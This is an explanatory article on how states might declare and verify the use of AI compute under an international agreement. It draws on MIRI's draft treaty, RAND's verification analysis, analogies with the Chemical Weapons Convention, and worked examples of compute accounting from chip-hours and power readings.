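# Declaring and explaining what AI compute was used for

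## What would a state have to declare and explain about its AI compute?

Compute is the computing work that specialised AI chips do, or the capacity to do it. Several proposals for limiting AI by agreement between states focus on compute rather than software, because chips are physical objects, only a handful of firms make them, and the largest collections of them sit in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Under such an agreement, each state would tell the others what chips it has and what work they have done. Eventually, some state would also have to explain a measurement that does not match its declaration.

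Suppose state A has declared that one of its data centres serves a chatbot, with a finished model answering users' questions. State B studies satellite images of the cooling plant and readings from a power meter on the site, and concludes that the building draws far more power than a chatbot with that many users seems to need. B asks why. Several explanations would fit the same images and readings. The service may have grown faster than forecast, or the model may now write pages of working before each reply. A hospital group may have rented spare chips to adapt a model to medical records, and the weather service may have used the rest. Or A may be using the chatbot as a cover for training a new and much larger model, which the agreement forbids.

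### What the chips do

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does many multiplications and additions in parallel. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of how much computing a job took. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the number precision usual in training. Real jobs run below the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of the peak that a job reaches is its utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a thousand H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and sixteen would take about five years. A data centre houses such chips, often by the thousand, with the power supply, cooling and network that let them work as one machine.

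An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers. Pretraining sets them initially. For a language model, software feeds in an enormous amount of text, has the model predict the next fragment of a word, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this for weeks or months. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of examples, to suit it to a task or style. When the volume of extra data is large, this is called continued pretraining, and whether the result is still the same model is debatable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, without changing the weights.

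One chip can do all of this work because it all relies on multiplying large tables of numbers. Inference passes an input forward through the weights. Training does the same, then makes a backward pass to work out how each weight should change. Reinforcement learning can consist largely of inference, since the model has to produce many attempts to be scored. Simulations of weather or molecules use similar arithmetic. If the network between the chips is fast enough, an operator can switch between these kinds of work by loading different software.

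Arms control has dealt with some objects whose use was easier to identify than that of AI compute, and with others that were about as hard. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, draws on a comparison by the scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are fixed and recognisable, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent. A big AI cluster falls somewhere between the two. It is a large industrial installation and hard to hide, but the same machines may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

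### Declaring and explaining

The simplest thing for a state to declare is how many chips it has, of what type, and in which buildings. Inspectors can check this inventory by counting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, has drafted an agreement with a strict version of this. MIRI's *Summary* says states would have to move every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into monitored facilities. A cluster of sixteen H100s costs about $500,000 and is the size of one at a well-funded university laboratory.

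Even an honest national inventory can leave out much of the compute that a state's firms use. Before the United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. A government would have reasons to leave smuggled chips out of its inventory.

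A purpose claim states what particular compute was used for. It is harder to check than an inventory because a computation leaves behind only records and the people who remember it. The difficulty also depends on the kind of purpose claimed. Complete and accurate logs would settle whether "these chips ran inference only" is true, because that describes a kind of computation. A claim like "this model is for medical research" is harder to check because it describes an intention. The Chemical Weapons Convention does regulate by intention, since its general-purpose criterion prohibits or permits the same chemical according to its intended use. The compute proposals mostly try to avoid judging intentions by setting quantitative thresholds. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP. It would prohibit post-training (further training after pretraining) above 10²³ FLOP,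 and any training above 10²⁴ FLOP. These thresholds are low, given that about thirty models had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

Purpose still matters under MIRI's draft. Its ceilings apply to training, so a state whose power use looks suspicious could say that its chips were doing inference. Alternatively, it could say that the training was of a permitted kind, because the draft lets a technical body authorise certain specialised runs, such as narrow safety or medical work, and leaves scientific discovery and industrial automation open as fields of research. The first answer concerns only what the chips did, but the second also requires a judgement about what the resulting model could be used for, and a model trained on chemistry papers, for example, may have several uses.

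A state would declare its compute use on a schedule and in a set form, before any accusation. It would have to explain that use only when someone finds an anomaly, a mismatch between the declared use and what monitoring shows. A rival that asks about past use reveals part of what it has noticed, so a dishonest state can fit its explanation to the evidence it knows about. MIRI's draft allows five days for a reply, which is little time for a government to collect records from a private operator but also limits the time to fabricate them.

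A state could also decline to answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that other states could take a refusal as a sign of a real violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. It adds that an agreement could make non-cooperation itself a breach. Such a rule is probably necessary, but it means that a state with something to hide will nearly always offer some explanation, so the other side can infer very little from receiving one.

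### Accurate declarations and complete ones

Baker and colleagues divide the checking into two tasks, which cover most of the technical questions about compute declarations. The first is to verify declared uses, by confirming that models and their outputs were produced as the state claims and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require, such as having passed a safety test. The second is to verify that there are no large undeclared uses. The verifier, the state or international body that checks declarations, has to satisfy itself that the work of every known data centre is accounted for and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

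Baker and colleagues use "declared" to mean self-reported, preferably through technology that keeps models and data confidential, and "large-scale" to mean using thousands of AI chips over several months. As calculated earlier, a thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so a run that MIRI would forbid might be too small to count as large-scale under this definition. An agreement with ceilings as low as MIRI's would need finer monitoring than Baker and colleagues set out to provide.

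A state can pass either check and fail the other. In the chatbot case, A might hand over true records of every conversation the service handled but leave out the training run on the remaining chips. Its declaration would be accurate but incomplete. Or A might account for every chip-hour (one accelerator in use for one hour) but knowingly mislabel a third of them, which would make the declaration complete but partly false.

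Compute accounting connects the two by comparing the available compute with the compute that the declared work explains. If the verifier can confirm the declared jobs and how much compute each one needed, and the total comes close to what the chips could have done, the chips had little capacity left for undeclared work. B's question about the power bill is about completeness, because it concerns unexplained work in a known building. A's reply amounts to a new declaration, which B must then check for accuracy weeks or months after the event, using whatever evidence has survived.

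Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of assurance that B could use. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power draw. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper, which had not been peer reviewed, concludes that states could eventually become confident about compliance, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until much more research and engineering is done. The human sources need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. If B had to ask its question today, it would rely mostly on meter readings, national intelligence, and people willing to talk.

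### Where things stand in December 2026

As far as public reporting shows, no agreement between states requires them to declare or explain their AI compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists the EU, the United States and China among those with their own rules or initiatives that make developers report on their systems, and adds that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside verification. Those reports cover models, not the use of data centres. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's binding rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public. A model that is never offered to the public would therefore seem to fall outside those rules.

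The United States and China have a dialogue on AI but little else. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held a first round on AI in September 2026, as part of the trade talks. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to Reuters reporting relayed in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI).

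Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor it.

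*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from UDN, said a further round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, still described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Florida.

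An incident hotline is very different from a compute declaration, but it has a smaller version of the same problem, because one government can use it to explain an incident but the other can't use it to check the explanation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents from one country accidentally getting into the other's sensitive infrastructure. He writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

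Analysts do not expect a treaty soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported before the Shenzhen meeting. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of MIRI's draft, that the political will does not yet exist. Declarations might still come before limits. MIRI sketches a path in which the two countries first track their own chips, then periodically tell each other about the hardware behind their most consequential systems, and only later negotiate limits.

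Other proposals would require less. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026) examines how the two countries could turn shared goals into concrete claims that can be checked through oversight, technical proofs or the computing infrastructure itself. It calls for joint research and testing first, since the methods vary in maturity. IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. The War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical US-China agreement under which states would declare in advance any training run above a set size. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, it would request managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets.

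MIRI's draft goes furthest, with registered chips, verified use, challenge inspections at short notice and the five-day deadline for answers. An Executive Council would arbitrate disputes and confirm violations by unanimous consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. On the summary's wording, either one could veto a finding that its own explanation was false. The other would then have to rely on the draft's article on protective actions, which range from trade restrictions to cyber or military attack. That article calls for "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence.

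## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibit by purpose?

To show that a state attempted something, an accuser has to show what the state intended. Chemical arms control has had this difficulty for a century because several poison gases are also industrial raw materials. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts concluded that governments could not restrict the manufacture of war gases because peacetime industry used so much of them. Some delegates thought the law might at least limit quantities, but the majority thought that was impracticable too, according to *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history of the early negotiations on the blog The Trench. The conference settled for banning the use of gas in war.

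The draft treaty before the disarmament conference of 1932–34 offered a way round the problem. It was the first to set out in full the general-purpose criterion, under which the status of a substance depends on what its owner intends to do with it. States put the criterion into the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Writing on the British foreign ministry's blog, a participant in the chemical weapons talks called the criterion one of the negotiators' key achievements (FCDO, 2022).

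### Every toxic chemical, with exceptions

Article II(1)(a) of the Convention classifies all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, defines a toxic chemical as one whose chemical action on living things can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. A tanker of chlorine is therefore legally a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use that needs roughly that much chlorine.

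Article II(9) lists the permitted purposes:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The military exception lets an army keep toxic chemicals that it wants for reasons other than their toxicity. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* gives fuels, lubricants and cleaning fluids as examples. It also explains that the negotiators defined weapons broadly to cover unknown and future agents as well as familiar ones. A list of banned substances would have missed any agent that a state had invented and kept secret.

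Intention is hard to prove, so in practice the prohibition depends mostly on the words "types and quantities". The US commentary gives the example of police who want to recapture escaped prisoners. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but nerve gas is not a type of chemical that fits it. A state that names a purpose also commits itself to a rough figure for how much of the chemical that purpose requires, and an inspector can check the figure against delivery notes, tank levels and production logs. The purpose must be permitted and the types and quantities must fit it, so a state with far too much of a chemical is in breach even if nobody can show what it intended.

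### Chlorine as an example

German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres in April 1915, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS). Chlorine is also a standard disinfectant for drinking water. A city waterworks that treats 300,000 cubic metres of water a day with two grams of chlorine per cubic metre would use 600 kilograms a day, or about 220 tonnes a year, which is more than the Ypres release. The size of a chlorine order alone therefore doesn't show whether the chlorine is meant for a weapon.

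But if the waterworks received 400 tonnes during the year and its tanks are no fuller than at the start, about 180 tonnes are unaccounted for. The managers may say that the missing chemical leaked, that a dirtier river needed a bigger dose, or that they resold it to a paper mill. Each explanation would normally leave records, such as repair reports, water tests or an invoice, so the inspector can investigate intent by checking them.

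The test gets weaker as the legitimate trade grows. If a country makes a million tonnes of chlorine a year and its books balance to within 0.1%, the error could be as much as 1,000 tonnes, or six times the amount released at Ypres. The books would not reveal a diversion of that amount, so inspectors would need some other sign, such as gas cylinders in an army depot.

### The schedules

Nobody could inspect every site that handles a toxic chemical, so the negotiators drew up three lists, called schedules, of chemicals for routine checking. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have a history as weapons or a high potential for use as weapons, and that have little or no other use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could serve as weapons or as important ingredients in them, and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such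 as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War.

A state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, under the treaty text in NACWC's *Chemical Weapon Convention Act 2000* (NACWC is India's national authority for the Convention). The rules for other chemicals depend on thresholds. The thresholds below come from NACWC's *Thresholds*, its guidance on unscheduled chemicals, and the British guidance *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025).

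| Chemicals | Declaration needed above (per year) | Inspection possible above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes (30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine) | 200 tonnes |

For each Schedule 2 chemical, a state also reports how much the whole country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out. These figures allow the waterworks calculation at national scale, where the amount that came in should match the amount that went out or stayed in stock. One state's exports should also match another's imports.

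One rule about factories does not depend on the owner's intent. A plant counts as a chemical weapons production facility if its final stage makes a Schedule 1 chemical, or any other chemical that could be used in weapons and for which the country has no permitted use above one tonne a year. The rule has exemptions for small plants and by-products. To apply it, an inspector has to know how much of the chemical the country could legitimately use.

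The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* warns that the schedules do not define chemical weapons, so an unscheduled chemical can still be one. Chlorine, for example, is unscheduled and is not an organic compound, so none of these thresholds applies to it. The Convention instead requires each state to take the "necessary measures" to ensure that all toxic chemicals are used only for permitted purposes. Perry Robinson (1998), in *The CWC Verification Regime*, points out that for most chemicals this makes each government's national authority, not the OPCW, responsible for applying the purpose criterion. That may be enough to catch a rogue company, but it offers little protection if the government itself is cheating. In that case, another state can demand a short-notice challenge inspection of any site, which the accused state has no right to refuse.

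### The biological version

The Biological Weapons Convention has the same kind of rule but no verification system. Its Article I bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. This wording does not mention intention, and it is arguably the better test because outsiders can assess a justification.

The biological treaty, however, has no inspectorate to assess purpose. When Perry Robinson was writing, its members were negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. He recalls that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after the treaty took effect, and built large-scale production capacity for them inside its civilian drug and biotechnology industry. Quantity is also a poorer guide in biology, because a small culture can grow into a large one in a fermenter.

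### Where the criterion has come under strain

Protective research is hard to distinguish from weapons work because defenders need the same agents as attackers. Nobody can be sure that a gas-mask filter stops a nerve agent without testing it against some. An inspector therefore cannot judge purpose by the type of chemical and has to rely on quantity. The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) allows a state one protective facility besides its main small-scale plant, with a limit of 10 kilograms a year. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare it, but this exemption does not cover protective work. The drafters seem to have trusted claims of defensive purpose less than claims of medical purpose.

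Law enforcement raises a different problem because it has no obvious upper limit on quantity. The Convention lets police use riot control agents, such as tear gas, whose effects wear off soon after exposure, but forbids their use as a method of warfare. If the general-purpose criterion did not cover these agents, a state could stockpile any amount and call it police equipment. In *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, Chayes, Meselson and Smith argue that every riot control agent also meets the definition of a toxic chemical, so the condition on types and quantities applies to it. Their reading fits the text, since the definition includes "temporary incapacitation". Stronger incapacitants, which might knock out everyone in a building, are a greater worry. In *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, Pearson (2002) reported concern at a NATO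 workshop that work on "non-lethal" chemical weapons could seriously erode the Convention.

The Novichoks, a group of nerve agents from the Soviet programme, show how much the legal rule and everyday practice can differ. They were missing from the original schedules, which some people took for a gap in the ban. Pearson disagrees, because the general definition covered them from the start and the schedules "never could be" comprehensive. But the US commentary had predicted that most states would look to the schedules to decide what counts as a weapon. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records that states first amended the schedules in 2019. The Novichoks were among the additions, and an OPCW (2020) note then explained how the existing Schedule 1 declaration rules applied to the new entries. For the 22 years before the amendment, a Novichok stockpile would have been illegal even though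 the agents were not on any list that inspectors routinely checked.

### An equivalent clause for compute

A compute agreement that copied Article II(1)(a) might read like this:

> All computing on AI chips counts as prohibited AI development unless it serves a permitted purpose and its kind and amount fit that purpose.

The permitted purposes could include running finished models, fine-tuning them for particular tasks, scientific computing, safety testing, and military computing that does not depend on a prohibited model.

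This clause is much broader than the chemical rule, which applies only to toxic chemicals. A laboratory can measure toxicity, but computing has no equivalent property, so the clause would cover every weather centre and film studio with a rack of suitable chips. Drafters would need to narrow it, most likely with a numerical size threshold like MIRI's limit of sixteen H100s or its monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP.

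The forbidden purpose is also harder to name for AI. Someone who fills shells with sarin knows they are making a weapon. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and few developers would describe their aim that way. They would say they were building a better assistant, and might well mean it, but the model could still turn out to be dangerous.

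In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) propose a definition of AI weaponisation that covers the intentional use of AI to cause harm or gain an advantage in conflict. They concede that intent is difficult to prove and not enough for prevention, so they also include systems with an "objective immediate capability" to do such things, whatever the developer's stated aim. This addition is probably right for models that already exist, but it is less useful for deciding whether to allow a training run, because the capability appears only afterwards. Scher and colleagues would also have preferred MIRI's draft to limit capabilities, but they write that nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

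"Type" would mean the kind of work the chips did (inference, training or simulation) and, for training, also the method, the data and the size of the model. MIRI's draft already relies on some of these details. Any training run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques from an approved list, and the state must report all of the run's code and data beforehand.

"Quantity" would mean the FLOP or chip-hours that the stated purpose needs. State A claims that a hospital group used spare chips to adapt a model to medical records. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or fragment of a word). If the model has 70 billion weights and the records come to a billion tokens, one pass through them takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would finish in under twenty minutes. If those chips were busy for a month, one pass would account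 for about 1/2,400 of their work. The hospital group might reasonably repeat the job fifty times with different settings, but it would struggle to explain 2,400 passes.

A gap of that size is easy to judge, but smaller ones are not, because a programmer can innocently waste a lot of computing, whereas chemistry fixes how much of an ingredient goes into a product. Scale is also a problem, as it was with chlorine. A company that runs a chatbot on 100,000 H100s at the same utilisation could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, which is less than 0.1% of what its chips can do in a year. A run that MIRI would ban could therefore be too small to notice in the total computing of a legitimate service.

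Small quantities are also less reassuring for AI than for chemical weapons. Ten kilograms of nerve agent for testing masks is a tolerable risk because a war would take far more, and tests use the agent up. A state might similarly claim to be training a dangerous model to study defences against it, but anyone with the weights could copy them as often as they liked, so a single "protective" model would be as dangerous as a stockpile.

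### Ceilings and presumptions

A plain FLOP ceiling avoids most of these arguments because whether a training run is allowed depends on its size, not its purpose. Scher and colleagues note that treaties often use numerical caps to head off disputes over the meaning of words. Their example is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Either side could dispute the size of an explosion, but neither had to prove what the other was testing for. Their draft counts either the raw number of operations or the equivalent at a standard 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so that a developer gains nothing by switching to a different number format.

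Gupta and Reddie think such thresholds measure the wrong thing. They write that Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of weights, on small computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200, and that no plausible ceiling would cover these systems. They also argue that a threshold is easy to bargain away if the harm behind it isn't defined. The US government issued a compute-based export framework in January 2025, announced within four months that it would rescind it, and in December authorised sales of H200s to approved customers in China. It has since tightened the rules again. This second criticism applies to any ceiling, but the force of the first depends on the agreement's purpose. It is damaging if the aim is to control military AI in general, but much less so for MIRI, which wants to stop very capable general models and does not object to a small drone-targeting system.

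A more serious problem for MIRI's draft is that a fixed ceiling permits more capable models as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take under 4 × 10²² in three years, and would fall below the monitoring threshold of 10²² after a little over four. This is why their draft restricts research as well as training. It also lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately for thirty days in an emergency, after which the United States or China could veto the change. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would likewise let an international agency lower its compute limit to compensate for better algorithms. States would have to use these powers far more readily than the Convention's members have amended the schedules.

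Under MIRI's draft, AI development that exceeds the ceilings without the technical body's explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The Chemical Weapons Convention also starts with a presumption, since it treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless an exception applies. But a state can claim the exception after the event by showing that its purpose and the types and quantities of its chemicals fit that exception. Under MIRI's clause, purpose counts only when the state asks the technical body for permission. As the clause is worded, a state that trained a harmless medical model above the ceiling without asking would have no defence.

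The argument for such strictness is that it removes the incentive to invent a cover story. State B would have to prove only that the run happened, how large it was, and that nobody had authorised it, all of which are questions of record. But the presumption would sometimes be false, and the consequences could be severe. The law would treat a company that miscounted its FLOP as having tried to build superintelligence. The draft's protective actions, up to military attack, require credible evidence of such an attempt, and the presumption appears to supply the part of that evidence that is hardest to find. A safer clause might let the accused state rebut the presumption by handing over the model, code and logs within a fixed time. States could then offer cover stories again, but they would have to give inspectors the model to test.

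A project that stays under the ceiling can still be unlawful, because Article I of the draft separately forbids states from developing superintelligence "by any means". Similarly, the Convention can prohibit the use of a chemical that is not listed in its schedules.

A model's use can also change after training, which is where a purpose rule is weakest. The chemical ban still applies when the intended use changes, because it covers keeping and transferring chemicals as well as making them. If a general diverts chlorine from a waterworks to use as a weapon, the waterworks also has less chlorine than its records show. But a model trained to find flaws in a bank's software can be used the next day to find flaws in someone else's, and nothing goes missing from the bank. To enforce a purpose rule for AI, a verifier would have to monitor what every significant model does for as long as anyone keeps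 a copy.

The main advantage of a ceiling on training is that it applies before a model exists. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that once someone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm, an agreement would have to control inference too, which would require more invasive monitoring. But a ceiling does nothing about models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, many with weights that anyone can download, and their draft agreement limits only how much further training each may receive.

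## How does unexplained compute come to light?

A limit on training works only if someone notices the runs that a state leaves out of its declaration. A satellite picture or an informer might reveal one, but compute accounting is the systematic way to look for them in a known data centre. This is difficult because nobody can directly measure how fast a chip is computing, even with sensors attached to it.

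### Counting hours and subtracting

The verifier counts the chip-hours that a data centre used, works out how many the declared jobs should have needed, and subtracts.

It is easier to measure how much compute was used than to establish what it was used for. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on the power supply to each server, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras, with inspections to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Rented data centres also have billing records, because cloud firms charge for chips by time. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) think a customer would find these records very hard to falsify, although they offer little assurance if the cloud firm is part of the deception.

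Converting the declared jobs into chip-hours takes more judgement. The verifier first needs the number of operations in each job. For training, it can estimate this as six FLOP per weight per token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission, applied this rule to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation. The verifier could also rerun parts of a job with software that counts the operations.

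It then has to decide how long the chips should have taken, which depends on their utilisation. The simplest of the three methods that Baker and colleagues describe assumes that the operator ran its jobs efficiently:

> chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

The verifier assumes high utilisation. If it assumed low utilisation, an operator with better engineers could finish the declared jobs early and use the spare hours for a secret run.

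### An honest operator with 48 million hours to explain

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, which is 216 million chip-hours. Each chip peaks at 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about the same as an H100. The operator achieves 35% utilisation and declares all the computation the chips did, about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The operator has hidden nothing, but the verifier believes that a competent operator would reach 45% utilisation. The declared work would then have taken 168 million chip-hours, so the verifier can explain only 78% of the total. At 45% utilisation, the other 48 million chip-hours would be enough for about 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 77 times the 10²⁴ ceiling in MIRI's draft.

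At this scale, an error of ten percentage points in the utilisation estimate adds 10²⁴ FLOP of unexplained compute every 28 hours. To get the 90-day gap below MIRI's ceiling, the verifier would need to know utilisation to within about 0.13 percentage points. Even the operator may not know it that precisely from hour to hour. Baker and colleagues mention that throughput during Llama 3's training varied by 1–2% with the time of day, which at 35% utilisation is 0.35 to 0.7 percentage points.

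The method works better for smaller clusters or higher ceilings. With 1,000 chips, the same ten-point error would leave 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP unaccounted for over 90 days, just under MIRI's ceiling. If the ceiling were 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold temporarily set by a 2023 US executive order, even the gap at the 100,000-chip site would be too small for a forbidden run. But a state might combine the unexplained compute from several sites into a single run. Heim and colleagues raise a similar possibility for cloud customers, who could train a model in stages with one provider after another.

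### Where the missing hours go

Published utilisation figures vary by much more than the gap between 35% and 45%. Baker and colleagues put the utilisation of AI chips anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. For training language models, Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20–60%, taken from work published in 2022, before today's chips and methods. If a verifier assumed 60% for an operator that achieved 20%, two-thirds of the chip-hours would go unexplained.

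Memory accounts for much of the variation in utilisation. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) measured almost 3,000 training runs on six models of GPU, the most common kind of AI chip. Average utilisation was about 1% when a chip handled one example at a time, and 28–44% when it handled 128 together. With a single example, the chip is "memory-bound", meaning it spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. A service that has to answer quickly may have to accept low utilisation, because it can't always wait for a large batch of requests. If a chatbot ran at 10% utilisation and the verifier assumed 45%, its declared work would explain only 22% of its chip-hours.

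Recomputation is another cause of unexplained compute. The backward pass in training needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so the software often discards some and calculates them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both figures are correct, because the smaller is model FLOP, the operations that the job needs, and the larger is hardware FLOP, which includes the repeated calculations.

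Failures can also leave compute unexplained. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, Erben and colleagues write, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, which can stop a job and destroy any unsaved progress. They cite an estimate that failures every three hours cut utilisation during Llama 3's training by only about 1%. But 1% of the declared work in the 100,000-chip example is 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times MIRI's ceiling. Engineers also abandon whole runs because a model isn't learning properly. These runs use compute but leave no finished model, so an operator that omitted them to keep its records tidy would declare less compute than it used.

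Compute can go unexplained because the chips were idle. A customer might reserve 10,000 chips for a month and leave them unused for ten days while it fixes its data. The bill would include 2.4 million chip-hours with no matching work, enough for about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 45% utilisation. Heim and colleagues distinguish the theoretical budget, which is what the rented chips could have done, from an empirical budget based on measurements of the chips' activity. Billing data gives only the theoretical budget. A power meter on each server would help identify idle time, because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one.

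### Estimating operations from power

If a meter can show that a chip is busy, it might also show how much the chip is computing. The second method in Baker and colleagues' paper estimates the total number of operations directly:

> total operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

Here P(t) is the power draw at time t, and e(t) is the number of operations the chip gets out of each unit of energy. The verifier compares this total with:

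> operations explained = declared operations × (hardware FLOP ÷ model FLOP)

The ratio allows for recomputation. Baker and colleagues would keep it low, and a ratio of 1 allows none. A ratio of 1 would leave 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained for the operator that declared 10²⁵ FLOP and performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inference doesn't normally involve recomputation, so the method suits inference better than training.

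The difficult quantity is e(t). Enskat and Wiesner's results look encouraging at first. On each GPU, a straight line predicted power from utilisation to within about 10% on average. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size (the number of examples handled together) reduced the error to about 1%.

But a verifier would have to infer utilisation from power, often without knowing the format or the batch size. In the tests with one example at a time, the chips drew about 60% as much power as they did with batches of 128, though utilisation was below 1.3%. A fairly high power reading can therefore mean a lot of computing or hardly any. Even with larger batches, power rises too little with utilisation to allow a precise estimate. On Nvidia's A100, each extra percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 watts. The average error for that chip was 11%, which at a draw of 300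 watts is 33 watts, or roughly seven points of utilisation.

Sometimes the readings may leave several possibilities, with one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was running a finished one. Baker and colleagues show how an operator could exploit this. Suppose the readings from one server fit either 100 FLOP of job A or 200 FLOP of job B, and those from a second server fit either 200 FLOP of A or 100 FLOP of B. The operator claims it did 100 FLOP of A on the first server and 100 FLOP of B on the second, but it actually ran B on the first and A on the second, doing 200 FLOP of each. It can show results for everything it claimed and keep the other half of its work secret. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier reject any combination of claims that would have been an inefficient way to use the servers.

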